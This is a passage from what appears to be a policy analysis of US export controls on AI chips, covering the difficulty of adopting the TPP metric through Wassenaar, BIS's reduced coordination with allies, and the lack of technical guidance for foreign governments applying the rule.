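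It would be difficult to adopt TPP through Wassenaar, because Russia could block it and the United States bars Russia from buying advanced chips. Russia accepted APP in 2005, when relations were much better and the change relaxed controls on many ordinary computers. A group of allies could agree on TPP among themselves, but someone would have to organise the talks.

The United States has become less willing to coordinate with its allies. In March 2025 BIS ended its work in the Trade and Technology Council, a forum with the European Union. Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025) reports that Kessler wanted to avoid time-consuming formal talks with allies, and that four Democratic lawmakers warned this would make it harder to keep sensitive technology from China. Timura and Toussaint write that BIS has reduced its coordination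 with allies but not ended it.

Technical advice matters here too, because a foreign government that copied TPP would have to apply it to its own companies' chips, including designs that the US notes do not clearly cover, such as chips that compress data or use number formats with shared scaling factors. The APP guide answered such questions, but the AI chip entry has no guide, so a foreign official has only the short technical notes to work from.
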